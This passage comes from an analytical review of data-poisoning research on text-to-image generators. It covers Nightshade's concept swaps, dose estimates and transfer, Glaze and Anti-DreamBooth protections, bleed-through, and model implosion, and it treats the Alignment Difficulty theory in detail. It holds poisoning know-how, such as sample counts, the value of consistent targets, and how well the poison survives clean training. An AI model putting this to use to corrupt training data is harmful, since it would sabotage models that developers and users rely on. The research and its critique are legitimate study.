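The same target word can turn into different wrong objects, depending on the poison. In the paper's sample pictures, a model poisoned on "hat" draws cakes, but in the attention maps "hat" becomes a banana. "Handbag" likewise becomes a toaster in one case and a fork in the other.

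The success rates count any failure to draw the target, so the evidence that the chosen destination appears instead comes from the sample pictures. The destination is usually easy to recognise in them once the model has been trained on 100 or more Nightshade samples. The attack therefore seems able to steer the model as well as break it, but we can't say how often it steers the model without a count of the failed dog pictures that show cats.

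Public use of the tool could also differ from the tests, where all the poison for a target led to a single destination. If many artists altered their dog pictures independently, some towards cats and others towards teapots, the effect might be weaker, since Nightshade's strength seems to come from the consistency of its samples. The errors might also be more varied. Thomson and Angus imagined a balloon that comes out first as an egg and then as a watermelon. That would fit poison with several destinations better than it fits the experiments, where someone who tried again would usually get another egg.

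### How much poison is a hundred samples?

Because of concept sparsity, the number of poison samples should be compared with the number of clean images of the same concept. If a concept appears in one of every thousand captions, an update with 100,000 pairs includes about 100 clean images of it. An attacker who adds 100 poison samples then supplies 0.1% of the update but about half of the samples for that concept.

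The size of the update therefore matters a lot. In the table below, only the number of clean pairs changes; the poison stays at 100 samples and the concept's frequency at 0.1%.

| Clean pairs in the update | Clean images of the concept | Poison as a share of all pairs | Poison as a share of the concept's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

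Only the first row matches the updates that Shan and colleagues tested. A company that updates its model with tens of millions of new pictures would be nearer the last row, where 100 samples might have much less effect.

It is hard to say how much less, but another of their experiments gives some idea. They gave the model they had trained from scratch more clean images related to the target, then measured how many Nightshade samples the attack needed to reach a 90% success rate, as measured by CLIP. The number rose in proportion to the number of clean images. On average, the attack succeeded when the poison equalled about 2% of the clean data related to the concept.

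When a model learns a concept for the first time, poison can work even if it makes up far less than half of the material. The 2% figure is only a rough average. For a concept with 2,260 related images, 2% would be 45 samples, but Shan and colleagues report a success rate of 70 to 80% with 50 samples, which is below the 90% mark.

The 2% rule doesn't apply to continued training. The finished models had been trained on an average of 986,000 images per concept, and 2% of that would be almost 20,000 poison samples, but about 100 were enough. Continued training uses only the new data. What the model learned from the old images is stored only in its weights, which the new data can change, so a small, consistent set of new examples can override a much larger set of old ones.

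By this rule, poisoning a model trained from scratch on a web-scale collection would take many more poisoned images. In LAION-Aesthetic, about 624,000 images relate to "dragon", so 2% is roughly 12,500. The same calculation gives about 1,400 for "alien" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait". These estimates assume that a relationship measured in a model trained on a million pairs still holds in one trained on hundreds of times more, and Shan and colleagues didn't train a model that large.

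People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge, so twelve thousand altered dragon images isn't an absurd number. But the download count doesn't measure how many images people altered, and the dragon images would all have to reach the same training set and preferably push the model toward the same error.

### How far the swap reaches

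After poisoning, the attention maps for "hat" and "handbag" highlighted a banana and a fork. This suggests that the model had not merely forgotten the words and drawn arbitrary objects in their place.

Rephrasing the prompt didn't help the user much, as expected if the poison changes the meaning of the word itself. When Shan and colleagues tested varied prompts with 200 poison samples per target, the attack's success rate stayed between 89% and 91%. Someone who asks for a blue dog, or a dog seen from behind, will usually not get a dog either. Related words such as "puppy" aren't a reliable workaround, because the poison's effect bleeds through to related concepts.

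A prompt can also contain two poisoned terms. Shan and colleagues poisoned one model so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionism. When they asked for a dog in the style of fantasy art, the model drew a cat in an impressionist style. The two attacks had been prepared separately, and neither cancelled the other. This makes sense if the network handles subject and style words somewhat independently, as it must to draw an ordinary dog in an ordinary style. It also suggests that artists can poison different concepts without coordinating, at least where the concepts are as different as an animal and a style. The published illustration is a set of sample pictures, which shows that two swaps can combine but not how reliably they do.

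Artists who use Nightshade usually don't know which model will train on their pictures. This could be a serious weakness, because Nightshade alters an image to suit a particular model's feature space. The researchers therefore tested poison made with one of their four models on another. With 200 samples, the success rate measured by CLIP dropped but was still 72% or higher. Poison made with SDXL transferred best, possibly because a better model extracts more general features.

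Some transfer is to be expected, since encoders trained on similar pictures will often rate the same ones as alike. The transfer results show that the attack didn't depend on one exact model, but the three finished models in the study all date from 2022 or 2023. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the transformer-based generators that Duan and colleagues found to be dominant since late 2024.

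Shan and colleagues also tested whether more clean data would repair the damage. They continued to train a poisoned model on 200,000 clean samples, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. For a concept that appears in one caption out of a thousand, that training would include about 200 correct pictures. The same explanation accounts for why 200 correct pictures had so much less effect than a hundred false ones. The correct pictures vary and partly cancel out, while the poison samples are consistent with one another.

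Still, 200,000 samples is a small amount of training for a company, and the result doesn't show that the swap would last through every later stage of development. Duan and colleagues' "joker" backdoor faded during preference tuning on clean data, although that was a different attack on a different kind of model.

### Evidence from other laboratories

All of these success rates for Nightshade images come from the laboratory that built the tool. Later work by Ding and colleagues, in which "bird" turned into a chandelier, supports them. Several people worked on both papers, though, so it isn't an independent check. No other group seems to have published a full replication with a similar range of concepts and models.

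The dirty-label results have better outside support. Pan and colleagues, who weren't part of the Chicago team, produced wrong objects with false captions alone, though in a small dataset with a much higher share of poison. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues found that poisoning can make a model respond to harmless prompts, such as "a photo of a cat", with unsafe images, although the effect also spread to prompts they hadn't targeted. They studied a model that someone has maliciously modified, not one that picked up bad data from the web, so their work supports the claim that false pairs can redirect a concept but not the claim that artists could do this by posting pictures.

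*Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which describes a way to make generators add a company's logo to their pictures, also uses concept sparsity and credits the Nightshade paper for that part of the approach. If the logo appears only in images whose captions mention, say, a backpack, a low share of poison can be highly effective because few clean images interfere. Unlike in an identity swap, the user still gets a backpack, but the result suggests that the reasoning behind Nightshade holds in other researchers' experiments.

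Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Customization under Fire* that these attacks are ineffective against LoRA fine-tuning, in which users customise a model with small add-on files. Their claim concerns a different training method from the one in the original tests, so it is not a failed replication. The University of Cambridge reports that an international group of researchers found critical weaknesses in Glaze and Nightshade and concluded that the tools can't reliably stop models from training on artists' work.

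That conclusion is about protection, and it could be true even if every success rate in the Nightshade paper is accurate. The paper's single-concept tests measure what happens when a model trains on the altered pictures as they are. They don't cover a developer who recognises those pictures and leaves them out, or who undoes the changes to their pixels so that the photograph of a dog is again an ordinary training example with a correct caption.

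## Malformed anatomy: ratings, examples and fine-tuning experiments

There is much less evidence that poisoning makes models generate deformed bodies than that it makes them generate the wrong object. For base models, the only evidence is one set of human ratings and a handful of sample pictures, all from the Nightshade experiments. Personalisation experiments have produced many more distorted faces, but in models fine-tuned mostly or entirely on altered pictures.

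### The six-legged dog and the usability ratings

In the Nightshade paper, CLIP still classified many incoherent pictures as the target concept, including a six-legged dog and a strange-looking car. Shan and colleagues asked people whether the pictures CLIP had classified this way were usable. People rated 40% of them usable when the model had been trained on 25 Nightshade samples, and 20% when it had been trained on 50.

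These percentages leave out the pictures that CLIP had already rejected. At 50 samples, the attack succeeded 70 to 80% of the time, so only 20 to 30% of the pictures still passed as the target concept. If a fifth of those were usable, someone who asked for a dog would get a usable picture of one about 4 to 6% of the time. Another 16 to 24% of all pictures would pass as dogs but be unusable. Malformed dogs that CLIP accepted could make up at most roughly that share, assuming that the ratings and the success rates describe similar sets of pictures.

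The true share of malformed dogs could be far lower, because raters judged whether a picture was usable and might have rejected one for being blurred, badly composed or smeared with odd colours. The strange car, for example, has no anatomy. Some of the rejected pictures would probably have been unusable even without poison, since clean generators of that period also drew extra limbs.

The fall from 40% to 20% is better evidence than either figure alone. Adding 25 poison samples wouldn't make ordinary mistakes more common, so the poison was probably making the surviving pictures worse. But CLIP also accepted fewer pictures at 50 samples, so the raters were judging a different selection.

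Press coverage made the deformed animals better known than the ratings. MIT Technology Review, which had an exclusive preview of the research, reported in *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* (October 2023) that 50 poisoned images of dogs led Stable Diffusion to draw creatures with too many limbs and cartoonish faces. With 300, the dogs looked like cats. Document Journal's *The tool sabotages machine learning models from the inside* (2023) also gave the figure of 50 images and described extra limbs and distorted faces.

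Both articles describe the Chicago team's own tests, so they don't add independent observations. Neither reports how many of the pictures had extra limbs. A cartoonish face isn't necessarily malformed, and if the prompt asked for a photograph, it might be closer to style confusion. The six-legged dogs that Thomson and Angus mentioned two months later may well be based on the same few pictures.

### Competing associations or damaged pixels

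Deformed dogs appear at 25 to 50 samples and recognisable cats at 100 or more, so the deformed dogs could be intermediate states, in which the poison has weakened the link between "dog" and pictures of dogs without fully replacing it. At each denoising step, the word would then steer the picture partly towards a dog and partly towards a cat. If the dog's legs and the cat's legs were in slightly different places, the finished animal might have both sets.

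The Chicago team had made a similar argument about art styles in *Glaze* (2023), the paper on its earlier protection tool. A generator's feature space is continuous, so a small shift in how the model represents a style produces a blend of two styles instead of a clean switch. Such blends are often incoherent, as in the paper's example of a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes mixed in. Extending the argument to anatomy, to say that a blend of two animals has too many legs, requires a further inference.

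No published experiment seems to have tested this explanation for bodies, although its predictions would be easy to check. If it is right, the share of malformed dogs should rise with the first few poisoned samples, then fall as the model produces more cats. The faults should also depend on the destination concept, so half-converted dogs should be malformed in different ways when "dog" is poisoned towards bicycles than when it is poisoned towards cats.

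Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve a second concept, is that training on Nightshade's altered pixels damages a model's drawing more generally. Mislabelled pictures with unaltered pixels could help separate the two explanations. If ordinary cat photographs captioned "dog" also produced six-legged dogs at intermediate doses, competition between associations would be the better explanation. Shan and colleagues ran both kinds of attack, but their usability figures at 25 and 50 samples are for Nightshade.

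### No counts of hands or limbs

No published poisoning study seems to have counted the legs, arms or fingers in a poisoned model's pictures and compared the counts with those from a control model. Thomson and Angus's prediction about hands is therefore untested.

It is also one of their less well-founded predictions, because nothing about how poisoning works would make it affect hands in particular. Poison aimed at "dog" could affect hands only indirectly, through bleed-through or implosion, and poison aimed at "hand" should mostly replace hands with something else. An intermediate dose might produce malformed hands for the same reason it might produce six-legged dogs, but that reason is untested.

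Hands would be a practical place to start counting faults, since Wang and colleagues' fault detector did much better on hands than on legs. The closest existing measurements are of faces and come from work on personalisation.

### Glaze and the imitation of an artist's style

Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth alter pictures so that personalisation goes wrong. Glaze shifts the features of an artist's pictures towards a different style while limiting the visible change. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one artist's work at a time, with the artist's name in every caption. They did this for four living artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces, and for 195 historical artists. They then prompted each model for new pictures in the artist's style.

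Artists in the study saw four of these imitations next to four originals and rated how well the protection had worked. With Glaze, 93 to 94% of the ratings were "successful" or "very successful", compared with 4 to 5% without it. The researchers also used CLIP to classify the genre of each imitation. The original artist's genre was missing from CLIP's top three predictions for 96% of the imitations with Glaze and for about 2% or fewer without it.

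The typical result is therefore a picture in the wrong style or a muddle of two styles. The artists' ratings don't distinguish these style failures from poor picture quality. With DALL·E-mega, a weaker generator, artists rated the protection successful about 30% of the time when there was no protection, which the researchers attribute to the poor quality of its pictures. CLIP's genre guesses have the opposite weakness because they ignore quality.

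Neither measure tests for malformed bodies, and there is some reason to doubt that Glaze causes them. The program makes a copy of the artwork in another style, with the same subject and layout, and then alters the original so that its features move towards the copy's. Because the two versions differ mainly in style, the alteration mostly affects style. An automatic captioning program still described the protected pictures correctly. The researchers mention flaws around faces in a test where the imitator had added noise to the artworks and then tried to clean up the results, so the noise could have caused those flaws.

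The ratings also apply to an early version of the tool. According to the project's home page, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.2 is now available, and version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack.

### Missing faces and lost likeness in Anti-DreamBooth

Anti-DreamBooth is meant to stop people from using DreamBooth to make fake pictures of a particular person. DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of someone, with captions that refer to the person by a rare string such as "sks". Anti-DreamBooth makes small changes to the photographs that increase the denoising network's error. These changes make it harder for the model to learn the person's face, rather than steering it towards some other picture.

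Le, Phung and colleagues tested this in *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) on 50 people from each of two collections of celebrity photographs, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. For each person, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on four photographs and generated 30 pictures per prompt. One program checked each picture for a face. If it found one, another program gave the face a likeness score, which is higher the more closely the face matches the person's real photographs.

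With the prompt "a photo of sks person", the share of VGGFace2 pictures with no detectable face rose from 7% to 63%, and the likeness score fell from 0.63 to 0.33. The effect on CelebA-HQ was much smaller, with missing faces rising from 10% to 31% and likeness falling from 0.68 to 0.50. Le and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it shows that even with 50 people, results can depend heavily on the photographs used.

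They also showed people six pictures from each VGGFace2 model and asked how many were of good quality and how many showed the right person. The average number of good pictures fell from 4.72 to 0.42, while the number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16. The participants must have recognised the person in some pictures they considered bad.

Face-detection failure is the closest this literature comes to a count of malformed bodies, but it is a rough measure. The detector may fail because the face is grossly distorted, noise covers it, or the picture doesn't show a person. It might also accept a face with an obvious fault. Le and colleagues count all of these as successful protection, along with a well-drawn face that belongs to someone else.

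One of their tests may have produced mostly ordinary faces that didn't look like the person. They fine-tuned models on protected photographs with the caption "a dslr portrait of sks person", then prompted the models for "a photo of sks person". Only 7% of the pictures lacked a detectable face, the same as without protection, and a score for face quality was nearly normal at 0.69. But the likeness score was 0.15, lower than in the main test. The mismatch between the two prompts may explain some of the low likeness score, since a clean model might also draw the person less well under an unfamiliar prompt.

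A later paper, *Privacy Protection Against Personalized Text-to-Image Synthesis via Cross-image Consistency Constraints* (2025), compares a new protection method with seven earlier ones and also treats missing faces and likeness as the key scores. But it gives a picture with no detectable face a likeness of zero, whereas Le and colleagues describe scoring likeness only when the program finds a face. The zeros pull the average down, so likeness scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

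### When and where the damage happens

Textual Inversion, another personalisation method, changes much less of the model than DreamBooth does. It trains only the vector for one new word, which stands for the new object. The generator stays the same, so if the results are bad, the new vector must be guiding it wrongly.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of protective alteration on this method with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model learned one object at a time and generated 120 pictures of each. DINOv2, an image recognition model, then scored how closely these pictures resembled clean photographs of the object. The average score was 0.46 after training on clean photographs and between 0.10 and 0.33 after training on altered ones. In the paper's examples, the pictures generated after training on altered photographs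 contain visible noise and have lost much of the object's shape, colour and texture.

To find which parts of a picture the new word affected, Styborski and colleagues replaced the word's vector with random ones and mapped where the network's prediction changed. After training on clean photographs, the map highlighted the object, but after training on altered ones it was noisy and spread far into the background. Training on clean photographs also reduced the error mainly on the object, while training on altered ones reduced it by about the same proportion everywhere. The word had come to stand for the disturbance across the whole picture as well as for the object.

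(They made these maps because they found cross-attention maps unreliable. The text encoder mixes information between words before the cross-attention layers receive it, so the map for "puppy" can be dim even when the picture contains a puppy. That is a reason for some caution about attention maps in other poisoning studies, though the chandelier in Ding and colleagues' map for "bird" was clear enough.)

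When the damage occurs depends on how much noise the training program adds. When a picture is almost pure noise, the network can predict the noise by returning its input, so there is little error to learn from. When there is almost no noise, the best guess is close to zero whatever the caption contains. Most of the training signal for the new word therefore comes from light to moderate noise. Alterations designed to increase the denoising error are strongest in the same range, because the program that creates them uses the same formula as the training program.

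This might explain why the outputs show noisy textures more than extra limbs. Under light noise, the layout of a photograph is still visible, so the network has less to learn about where the legs go than about surfaces and fine detail. That is an inference, but it fits another test by Styborski and colleagues. When they made the training ignore everything outside the object, the new word tended to produce the right shape with the wrong colour and texture.

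The inference may not apply to Nightshade. Styborski and colleagues also tried training only on heavily noised pictures, to avoid the range where the alterations are strongest. This raised the similarity score from 0.10 to 0.25 for an alteration that targets the denoising network, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 for one that targets the image encoder. Nightshade and Glaze target the encoder, and Mist combines both approaches, so these tools could do more of their damage under heavy noise, where the model determines the layout.

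These alterations are also fairly easy to undo. Styborski and colleagues combined JPEG compression, training on noisier pictures and a mask over the background, which restored the average similarity to 0.46, the same as with clean photographs. In Le and colleagues' tests, compression alone reduced the share of missing faces from 63% to between 8% and 19%, although a general score for image quality remained poor. Hönig and colleagues also concluded in 2024 that simple methods can remove this kind of protection.

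### Why four photographs are a poor guide to a base model

The main difference is the share of altered pictures. Le and colleagues varied it by replacing some of the four protected photographs with clean ones:

| Protected photographs | Clean photographs | Pictures with no detectable face | Likeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
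| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

When one photograph in four was protected, Anti-DreamBooth's effect almost disappeared, though a quarter is far more than the 0.1% of poison in Shan and colleagues' updates. Glaze held up better, and raters still judged the protection successful in 87% of ratings when a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected. Part of the reason may be that Glaze moves all of an artist's pictures towards the same style, while Anti-DreamBooth doesn't alter photographs towards a shared target. The two studies also measured different things, and an artist may reject an imitation for much smaller faults than a missing face.

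Steering every image towards the same target doesn't always help, however. When Le and colleagues steered all four photographs towards a single picture, the results were close to those with no protection. Nightshade's strength, by contrast, seems to come mainly from consistent steering. If the two settings differ even on this point, it is risky to assume that other results carry over.

Personalisation also repeats the same few pictures many times. In one of Styborski and colleagues' tests, the model trained for 5,000 steps on five photographs, so it processed each one about 1,000 times. Developers who train on hundreds of millions of pictures can't repeat each one that often. Anti-DreamBooth takes advantage of this repetition. Le and colleagues expect the model to fit the altered photographs so closely that it gets worse at reproducing clean ones.

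A string like "sks" also means almost nothing to the model before fine-tuning, so the model learns nearly everything about the person from the altered photographs. But it has already learned what "dog" means from a very large number of pictures, most of which show four legs. To make a base model draw six-legged dogs, the poisoned data would have to alter that meaning without replacing it.

Even within personalisation, changing the prompt can remove much of the damage. When Le and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the protection raised the share of images with missing faces from 5% to 80% for "a photo of sks person", but only from 8% to 17% for "a dslr portrait of sks person". By contrast, Nightshade's success rate hardly changed when Shan and colleagues reworded their prompts.

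## Damage to prompts that were never poisoned: experiments and theory

Poisoning "dog" also damages the images a model generates for related words such as "puppy", and the damage weakens as words get further in meaning from "dog". Poisoning hundreds of concepts in the same model makes it fail even on prompts unrelated to any of them.

### How far the damage spreads from one word

To measure bleed-through, Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept at a time in SDXL and tested the model on about 2,000 others. They sorted these by the distance between each concept's text vector and the poisoned concept's. They count two words as related if their vectors are less than 4.8 apart, a cut-off based on measurements of synonyms. The percentages below are the average share of pictures that CLIP classified as wrong.

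| Distance from the target | Average number of concepts | 100 poison samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 100 poisoned samples, the five closest concepts were damaged almost as much as the target. The 5% failure rate for distant concepts is not evidence of damage, since clean models can fail up to 8% of the time. A single attack therefore harmed about 70 of 2,000 concepts, 52 of them much less than the target.

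Adding more poison mainly spreads the damage to more concepts. Going from 100 poison samples to 300 raises the target's failure rate, which was already high, by 12 points. The rate rises by 33 points for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9 from the target, which are unrelated to it by the researchers' cut-off. A substitute word that still works in a lightly poisoned model may therefore fail in a heavily poisoned one.

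The wording of the poisoned captions also matters. In the standard attack, every caption contained the target word. When Shan and colleagues let some captions mention only related things, using 200 samples, the failure rate for concepts at a distance of 3 to 6 from the target rose from 79% to 90%. The failure rate for the target itself fell from 96% to 94%.

### Artists' names and poisoned styles

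Distance between words doesn't fully explain which prompts fail, as the failure on Michael Whelan's name suggested. The model that Shan and colleagues poisoned on "fantasy art" also failed on "dragon", although the two terms have very different text vectors. It still drew pictures in the style of Van Gogh normally.

Those are sample pictures, but the same paper includes a larger test with 195 artists and 28 art styles. The researchers poisoned a style such as cubism in four models, then prompted each model for "a painting by Picasso" without mentioning the style. With 100 poison samples, 77% to 81% of the pictures were wrong, depending on the model. With 300, the range was 96% to 99%, about the same as for the poisoned style itself.

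These rates may be somewhat too high. CLIP presumably counted a picture as wrong if it assigned the picture a style other than the one associated with the artist, and Picasso painted in several styles. A clean model would then sometimes fail too, and the paper doesn't give a clean model's failure rate for artists' names. But a constant rate of such errors couldn't explain why the failure rate climbs towards 100% as the amount of poison increases.

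One possible explanation is that the model learned "Michael Whelan" and "fantasy art" from similar pictures, perhaps including some of the same ones. Both phrases would then use the same parts of the network to draw fantasy scenes, so poisoning one phrase would also affect the other. If so, bleed-through should depend on how similar two concepts look in pictures as well as how similar their words are.

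### Similarity measured in pictures

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 5 to 50 pictures of a hateful internet meme, all captioned "a photo of a cat". In other runs, the caption named a dog. They repeated this with four memes and used BLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how closely the pictures generated after fine-tuning resembled the meme.

Twenty samples were enough to make "a photo of a cat" produce something close to the meme in every case, but "a photo of a dog" could produce it too. With the meme that the model learned most easily, even prompts for a truck and an airplane did. Poisoning with that meme also made the model worse on a general test of 2,000 everyday captions, raising its FID from 40.4 to 91.9.

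To explain the spread, Wu and colleagues used the unpoisoned model to generate 100 pictures for each prompt. For each pair of prompts, they averaged the BLIP similarity between every picture in one set and every picture in the other. Cats and trucks, the least similar pair involving "cat", still scored 60%. For every meme and both targets, the poison affected a concept more when its pictures were more similar to the target's.

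This is weak evidence by itself, because each comparison involved only three concepts besides the target, but it fits the results for artists' names well. Clean pictures for "fantasy art" and "a painting by Michael Whelan" would probably score as similar, even if the phrases themselves are far apart. Applying the measure to the 195 artists would test this, but nobody seems to have done so.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, poison aimed at "cat" also ruined "truck", a much wider spread than Shan and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that Wu and colleagues trained only on poison, repeating the same few pictures 40 times, with no clean pictures of trucks to preserve the meaning of that word. The captions may also have contributed. The poisoned captions and the test prompts all began with "a photo of a", so the model may have partly associated the meme with that phrase. Neither condition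 would hold for a model trained on ordinary web pictures with some poison among them.

The same experiment is relevant to the six-legged dog. With five samples of one meme, the model drew some real cats and some cats with features of the meme, such as its cartoon look. With 50, the ears and whiskers had almost disappeared. A word whose meaning has only partly changed can therefore produce blends of two subjects, as the explanation based on competing associations requires. But Wu and colleagues did not count limbs, and the blends were of faces and drawing styles.

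### Hundreds of poisoned words in one model

Implosion begins with many ordinary attacks. Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random from the training captions and poisoned each with 100 Nightshade samples. They gave the model 20,000 everyday captions and measured CLIP alignment and FID. All the damage came from one round of training, unlike model collapse, a gradual decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own pictures.

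The table shows the results for SDXL and for the model the researchers trained from scratch. It also gives the share of poison in each training set, assuming they added the poison to 100,000 clean pairs for SDXL and to a million for the other model.

| Model | Poisoned concepts | Poison samples | Share of training set | Alignment | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
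| SDXL | 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL | 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| From scratch | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| From scratch | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| From scratch | 250 | 25,000 | 2% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| From scratch | 500 | 50,000 | 5% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| From scratch | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9% | 0.22 | 44.2 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL did worse on both measures than AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017, which scored 0.26 and 35.5. Pictures for the unpoisoned prompts "a person", "a painting" and "seashell" were noticeably worse. With 500 or more poisoned concepts, they looked like random noise.

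For SDXL, this took 250 attacks, which are each small but together make up a fifth of the training set. The share may have been a third, because the paper's appendix gives the number of clean pairs as 50,000, not 100,000. By comparison, 0.1% can be enough to corrupt one concept.

The model trained from scratch needed a much smaller share of poison, falling to an alignment score of 0.24 at about 5% poison with 500 poisoned concepts. At 9% poison, it had lost more of its alignment score than SDXL had, and its poison covered ten times as many concepts. The number of poisoned concepts may therefore matter more than the overall share of poison, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle it.

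The FID values need caution. Shan and colleagues report 49.4 for a model that outputs pure noise, which is strangely low, since noise looks nothing like photographs and FID has no upper limit. In Wu and colleagues' study, FID reached 160 after training on 50 poison samples, although the pictures still showed recognisable cartoons. Part of that gap comes from the method, because computing FID from fewer pictures tends to raise it. Even the clean Stable Diffusion 2 scored 40.4 in Wu and colleagues' study, slightly worse than SDXL with 250 poisoned concepts in Shan and colleagues' study.

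It is therefore only safe to compare FID values within the same table. The steady rise from 15.0 to 47.4 is good evidence of damage, but the claim that an imploded model is close to random noise is less secure if it depends on the 49.4. The alignment scores give that claim some support. Noise scored 0.20, so a fall from 0.33 to 0.24 is about 70% of the way from clean SDXL to noise.

### Bleed-through added up, or something else

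Implosion could simply be the combined bleed-through from many attacks. One attack affects about 70 of 2,000 concepts. With 250 attacks spread at random over those 2,000, an average concept would have about nine poisoned concepts within a distance of 9, so most words would suffer some damage without any new mechanism.

Under that explanation, words with no poisoned neighbours should survive, but "seashell", which is far from most other concepts, degraded along with the rest. The model should also draw clear pictures of the wrong things, such as cats for "puppy". But its pictures were incoherent, whereas a model with one poisoned concept usually draws the wrong object quite well.

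Shan and colleagues suggested two other causes. Generators form the rough features of a picture before the details, so poison aimed at many specific things might damage rough features those things share. Mismatched images and captions might also make it harder for the network to learn how words and pictures correspond. The team left both ideas for later work, and several members pursued the second with Ding and colleagues.

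### Training as the matching of two graphs

Ding and colleagues replaced cross-attention training with a simpler problem that they could analyse. They imagined two graphs, or networks of points joined by lines. In the first, each point is a possible text vector and each line shows how similar two texts are. The second graph does the same for images.

In this framework, training means finding a rule that matches each text point with an image point. When someone types a prompt, the rule determines which image features to draw. The researchers call the problem supervised graph alignment because the captioned training images are examples of correct matches.

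Two principles guide the matching. A text should go with an image whose content is close to it, and two similar texts should go with two similar images. Poison samples violate one or both. Ding and colleagues combined the violations in a single number, Alignment Difficulty (AD):

$$AD(T) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\bigl|\,D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\,\bigr|$$

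The training set $T$ contains $N$ images $x_i$ with captions $y_i$. The first sum measures how far each image is from its own caption. For every pair of examples, the second sum compares the distance between their images with the distance between their captions. The researchers calculate all distances from CLIP vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sums, and the researchers used 0.8, which favours the first.

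A toy training set has three images: a bird captioned "bird", a chandelier captioned "chandelier", and a chandelier captioned "bird". Any distance is 0 between items of the same concept and 1 between items of different concepts. Only the third image mismatches its caption, so the first sum divided by $N$ is 1/3.

The false pair also causes mismatches in the comparisons, because its caption matches only the first example's and its image matches only the second's. Counting each comparison in both directions gives 4 mismatches out of 9. AD is then 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 4/9, or about 0.36. If the third image showed a bird, AD would be zero.

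AD depends only on the training data. Someone can calculate it before training, and the same data give the same number for every model.

### One theorem and two conjectures

With one poisoned concept, AD barely changes. If 40 of 50,000 training pairs are false, they can raise the first part of AD by at most 0.8 × 40/50,000, or 0.00064, and they affect the second part even less. By comparison, clean data in the main experiments had an AD of 0.441. Ding and colleagues conclude that the poisoned data are about as easy to learn as clean data. They conjecture that, given enough samples, the model therefore learns the false association as well as true ones, which would explain why a single attack produces a good picture of a chandelier instead of a garbled one.

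The theorem assumes that clean examples of different concepts are perfectly separate, as in the toy example, and that each poisoned concept gets the same number of poison samples. The researchers prove that, under these conditions, the poison can be arranged so that AD rises as more concepts are poisoned.

This result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because it doesn't show that every arrangement of the poison has this effect. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of concepts, since poisoning more concepts with the same number of samples each also increases the total amount of poison.

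The claim that a high AD ruins a model is also a conjecture. Ding and colleagues propose that as poison accumulates, every word becomes associated with its own clean images, its poisoned ones, and images of other concepts that the poison has tied to either. Above some level of AD, no practical model could learn all these associations. A model would instead learn a weighted average of the images, which may not look like anything.

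The limited capacity matters because a network that learned contradictory data perfectly would still draw either a good bird or a good chandelier each time. The theory therefore only works if there is a point at which the network can no longer distinguish the possibilities. It doesn't predict where that point is, and the researchers say it depends on the model's design, among other things.

### Tests of the theory

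The bird-to-chandelier attention maps fit the first conjecture, though they come from one prompt and only illustrate it. The poisoned word had taken on a clear new meaning, while the copy of the model in which "fish" was poisoned still drew an ordinary bird.

In the main experiment, Ding and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50,000 image-text pairs and poisoned up to 500 common nouns, using only 40 samples for each. They prompted the model for 1,000 nouns, half of which they never poisoned. They counted an image as usable if it passed thresholds for both CLIP alignment and aesthetics.

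| Poisoned concepts | Share of training set | Dirty-label AD | Dirty-label usable pictures | Clean-label AD | Clean-label usable pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88.4% | 0.441 | 88.4% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 57.6% | 0.446 | 66.3% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 41.6% | 0.453 | 55.2% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 35.6% | 0.465 | 47.3% |

The damage was nearly the same for poisoned and unpoisoned words. With 100 concepts under dirty-label attack, 64% of the pictures for poisoned words still passed the alignment threshold, compared with 66% for the others. Most of the poisoned words had apparently not taken on a new meaning, which is plausible because 40 mislabelled pictures are far too few to change a word's meaning reliably. Each attack in Shan and colleagues' version was strong enough to work alone, but this experiment suggests that many weak attacks can badly damage a model even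 if most of them would fail separately.

It is also evidence against the idea that implosion is only accumulated bleed-through. Of the unpoisoned nouns, 78% had no synonym in the list the researchers chose their targets from. If the damage faded with distance in meaning, those nouns should have done clearly better than the poisoned ones, but they did not.

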